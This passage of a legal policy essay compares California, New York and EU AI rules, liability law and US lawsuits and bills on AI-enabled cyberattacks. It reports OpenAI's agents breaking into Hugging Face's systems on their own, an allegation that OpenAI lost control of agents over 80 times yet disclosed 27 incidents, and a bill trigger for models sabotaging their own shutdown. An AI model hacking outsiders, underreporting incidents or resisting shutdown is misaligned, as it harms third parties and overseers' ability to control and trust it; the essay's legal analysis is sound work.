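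### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, who must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, review their assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law firm CMS points out in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid releasing a dangerous model, and doubts that the highest fine, $1 million per violation, would deter a large company.

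SB 53 may not require developers to consider an attack like the one on the invented hospital. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The hospital attack disabled one patient and caused $21 million of losses, far below both thresholds. To fall under the definition, a cyberattack must also be carried out by the model with "no meaningful human oversight". Criminals who pick the target and direct the model at each stage are overseeing it, so even a much larger attack of this kind might not count.

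New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to California's law, so New York will also rely mainly on published plans and incident reports. The original ban would have required officials to consider, before a release, the questions a negligence court considers afterwards, including whether defenders had had enough time to prepare.

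As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. An auditor who saw thousands of unreported flaws in a developer's files might shame the developer into reporting them. But checking whether a company follows its own plan protects hospitals only if the plan includes measures to protect them.

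### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to both assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and developers that don't sign it must show compliance another way. Signatories must always consider cyber offence, including the danger that a model lets less skilled people carry out serious attacks. That description fits the hospital's attackers much better than California's definition does, although a risk must still be large in scale to count as systemic.

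According to CMS, signatories can put a model on the EU market only if they find its systemic risk acceptable. This restrains releases, but the company is the first to judge what is acceptable. The European Commission can dispute that judgement, and since 2 August 2026 has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with California's $1 million per violation.

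The code also comes closest to requiring help for defenders. Its examples of safeguards include giving vetted users early access to a model, which would cover a head start for defenders, and offering tools that others can use to reduce the model's risks, which would cover a free patching tool. But a signatory can choose other safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests. The examples would matter most if those refusals proved easy to bypass, because the Commission could then ask why the developer hadn't tried early access or defensive tools.

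CMS is unsure whether the Act covers a model that its developer blocks in the EU but that someone elsewhere uses to break into European computers. If it doesn't, someone could attack a hospital in Lyon with a model that no European regulator had examined.

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will require a company that finds a flaw in a component of its own product to tell whoever maintains the component. The Act is due to apply in full from December 2027. A router maker will then have to report a flaw it finds in the Linux code it uses, but an AI developer that finds the same flaw while testing its model won't, unless it also sells a product containing that code. Extending the duty to AI developers would be a fairly small change, and most security researchers already accept the principle.

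| Law | Assess cyber risk | Publish a plan | Restrain release | Help defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic attacks with little human control | Yes | No explicit ban | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California | Yes | No explicit ban | No |
| EU AI Act and its code | Yes, if the risk is systemic | Mainly for the regulator | If the risk is unacceptable | Suggested, not required |
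| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Flaws in the company's own product | A policy for handling reports | No sale with known exploitable flaws | Report flaws in components |

### Compensation under the EU's new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for people who have been harmed. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. American courts have not settled whether software is one. Under the directive, a claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

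Only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and loss of data, but excludes property used only for work and data used for work. If the invented attack had happened in the EU, the patient could therefore seek compensation under the directive for her arm, but the hospital could not claim under it for its cancelled operations, scanners or records.

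As in America, the patient would struggle to show that the AI model was defective. She might do better against the maker of the remote-access software that the criminals broke into. Under the directive, a manufacturer can't reduce its liability by showing that someone else's act contributed to the damage, and the preamble gives the example of an outsider exploiting a cybersecurity flaw. The new rules may therefore do more to make software makers patch quickly than to make AI developers delay releases. The directive exempts volunteers who give away open-source software outside any commercial activity.

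### How a voluntary promise can become binding

Some developers have promised more than any statute requires, but they can withdraw those promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards the company intends to have as its models grow more dangerous, used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic removed the pledge in the February 2026 version.

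In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. President Trump called it "morally binding". *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports Senator Richard Blumenthal's reply that companies could simply decide to stop being morally bound. The White House had considered stronger measures after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in the spring. American Action Forum's *The Mythos Breakthrough* describes officials debating mandatory safety reviews and early government access.

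Blumenthal is right about the accord itself, but other laws can give a voluntary promise some legal force. Suppose a developer promises to give software makers 60 days to fix reported flaws before it releases any model that can write zero-day exploits, then releases one after 20 days. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety plans, so California's attorney general could seek a fine if the promise was part of the plan. If the developer made the promise to win customers, a regulator could sue it for misleading them. A patient injured in a later attack could also show the promise to a jury as evidence that the developer thought 60 days was practical.

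This gives companies a reason to promise less. A lawyer who reads "60 days" in a draft may suggest replacing it with "we work closely with defenders", which is almost impossible to break. Nobody can hold Anthropic to its old pledge when it releases a new model, though a claimant could cite the pledge to show that the company once considered a pause feasible. Legislators could remove much of this incentive by requiring safety plans to state, for instance, how many days defenders will get and how many flaws the developer has found but not reported. SB 53 lists topics that a plan must cover but leaves nearly all such commitments to the developer.

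### The suits over OpenAI's agents

The lawsuits over OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face will test some of these ideas. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, filed one in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, or causing its agents to do so. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that LASST also says OpenAI had switched off the filters that restrict dangerous cyber work and then failed to supervise the agents properly. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

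LASST expects OpenAI to say that the agents acted on their own, and answers with section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code. Under that section, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section matters a great deal if nobody at the company ordered the attack. It still lets developers argue that somebody else was at fault or that they couldn't have foreseen the harm. It would therefore help the patient in the invented case much less, because that developer would blame the criminals instead of the model.

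LASST may have trouble showing that it has a right to sue, since the agents didn't break into its computers and Hugging Face hasn't joined the case. According to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, LASST argues that it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to explaining the incident to regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). OpenAI can reply that LASST already warns people about AI as part of its normal work.

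Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and misleading business practices. He also accused the company of creating a public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies. If a court agrees, it will have punished a company for breaking a voluntary safety promise, which would give other developers a reason to keep the promises they publish.

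Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The incidents were not necessarily all cyberattacks. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, and that the company has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

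The state wants $2,500 from each of the two OpenAI companies for every violation. If a court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost them $400,000 in total, a small sum for OpenAI. But Californian courts have sometimes counted one violation per person misled, and a company with hundreds of millions of users could then owe an enormous sum. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and make its testing safe.

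The nuisance claim could eventually matter more for releases. A public nuisance unreasonably interferes with rights the whole community shares, as when a factory pollutes a town's air. Bonta argues that the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments. A hospital could make almost the same complaint about a model released without enough preparation.

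A court that finds a nuisance can order the defendant to pay for removing it. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld an order that three companies pay into a fund for clearing lead paint from older homes, and they later settled for $305 million. By analogy, a court might one day make an AI developer pay for patches, which no statute now does. But the paint companies were liable because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous, and the court didn't think that selling it alone would have been enough. A developer that tells customers not to use its model for attacks has a much better defence than the paint companies had.

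Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models until an outside body has approved its safeguards. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, is investigating whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have harmed consumers. 정's *美, 해킹 등 AI 사고 소송 활발...사전 예측 여부 관건* (2026), a Korean summary of New York Times reporting, describes both actions. The FTC can pursue companies for deceiving the public, so it could also act against a developer that breaks a promise to defenders.

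All these cases arose from concern about what developers' own agents did, mostly during testing. They could establish that a laboratory should have expected its model to attack outsiders, or that a safety policy counts as a statement to consumers. They could also force OpenAI to hand over emails that show what it knew about its models' abilities. But they probably won't establish whether a developer is responsible for a customer's crime or how long defenders need with a model before its release. California's complaint contrasts the safeguards on OpenAI's public models with their absence in testing, and OpenAI could quote that passage in a later case about a release.

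In another suit, which does concern releases, four non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco judge on 12 November to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Like LASST, these groups rely on unfair competition law and say they have had to divert resources (National Herald, *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants, seek halt to development*). They also want a ban on AI that keeps improving itself without human oversight.

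This goes far beyond asking for a head start, and a judge may be reluctant to halt most of an industry before a trial. It could also harm defenders, who would be limited to today's models while developers outside the court's jurisdiction improved theirs. A judge who took the complaint seriously could order something narrower, such as proof that a developer had reported its most dangerous findings before the next release.

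OpenAI has argued for broad access. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes its leaders' view that society can become resilient to AI as it did to cars, through better roads, traffic laws and seat belts, without stopping people from driving. The comparison is a reasonable argument against a total halt, but it also supports requiring developers to prepare, since American carmakers fitted seat belts to every new car because federal law required it.

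### What Congress is considering

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply federal hacking law to people who knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they didn't put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Murphy says executives could go to prison.

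The words "had reason to know" would give developers less reason to avoid testing. The word "safeguards" is less helpful because it most naturally means measures that stop the agent from hacking, such as refusals and monitoring. A developer might therefore comply while leaving hundreds of flaws unreported. To make hospitals safer, senators could add that reasonable safeguards include telling software makers about serious flaws the developer has found.

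Hawley's main argument is that companies will take more care if they have to pay for what their agents do. He compares AI to any other product that a company makes recklessly, and gives the example of an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency department. In *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts*, RedState (2026) replies that this is like making a carmaker pay because robbers escaped in its car, and that the hackers alone should be liable. The comparison would be fairer if the carmaker's own tests had shown that the car could open the bank's vault. The bill would also make a developer pay for a hack only if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards.

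RedState and some Republican senators also worry that heavy penalties would slow American companies while China catches up. Preparing defences would usually cost a developer far less than stopping development, so this worry is a better argument against a halt than against a modest duty to report flaws. But an American liability law would do little about foreign open-weight models like the DeepSeek model used in the PaperCut break-ins.

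An earlier bill from Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which opposes the bill, quotes a clause that would make developers liable if their "failure to exercise reasonable care" causes harm. This is close to existing negligence law, but victims could sue under federal law instead of depending on their state's courts. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* covers harm to businesses as well as consumers, which might help the hospital in the invented case.

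Other senators want to act before harm occurs. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes talks about a statutory duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would let the government block a model and would override state AI laws. Of these proposals, this one could most easily give defenders a head start, because an official could refuse to clear a model until its developer had reported the worst flaws. But if it overrode SB 53 and the secretary never asked for proof, the public would be worse off.

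The government has already restricted models without such a law. Two House members say the Commerce Department used export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their cyber abilities, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. Unlike those controls, a law written for the purpose could let vetted defenders keep access.

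The same two members, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to limit or shut down a model in an emergency. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists possible triggers, including a model that sabotages its own shutdown and unintended AI conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. A cyberattack may not qualify if the model did what the criminal using it asked. The bill covers only companies that offer a model through a hosted service and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A shutdown order wouldn't affect copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

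On 7 October, a House Democrat published a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic risks (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Another bill would require independent security audits of the most powerful models, according to Reuters. Democrats won control of Congress in November, which may improve the chances of such laws, but sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027.
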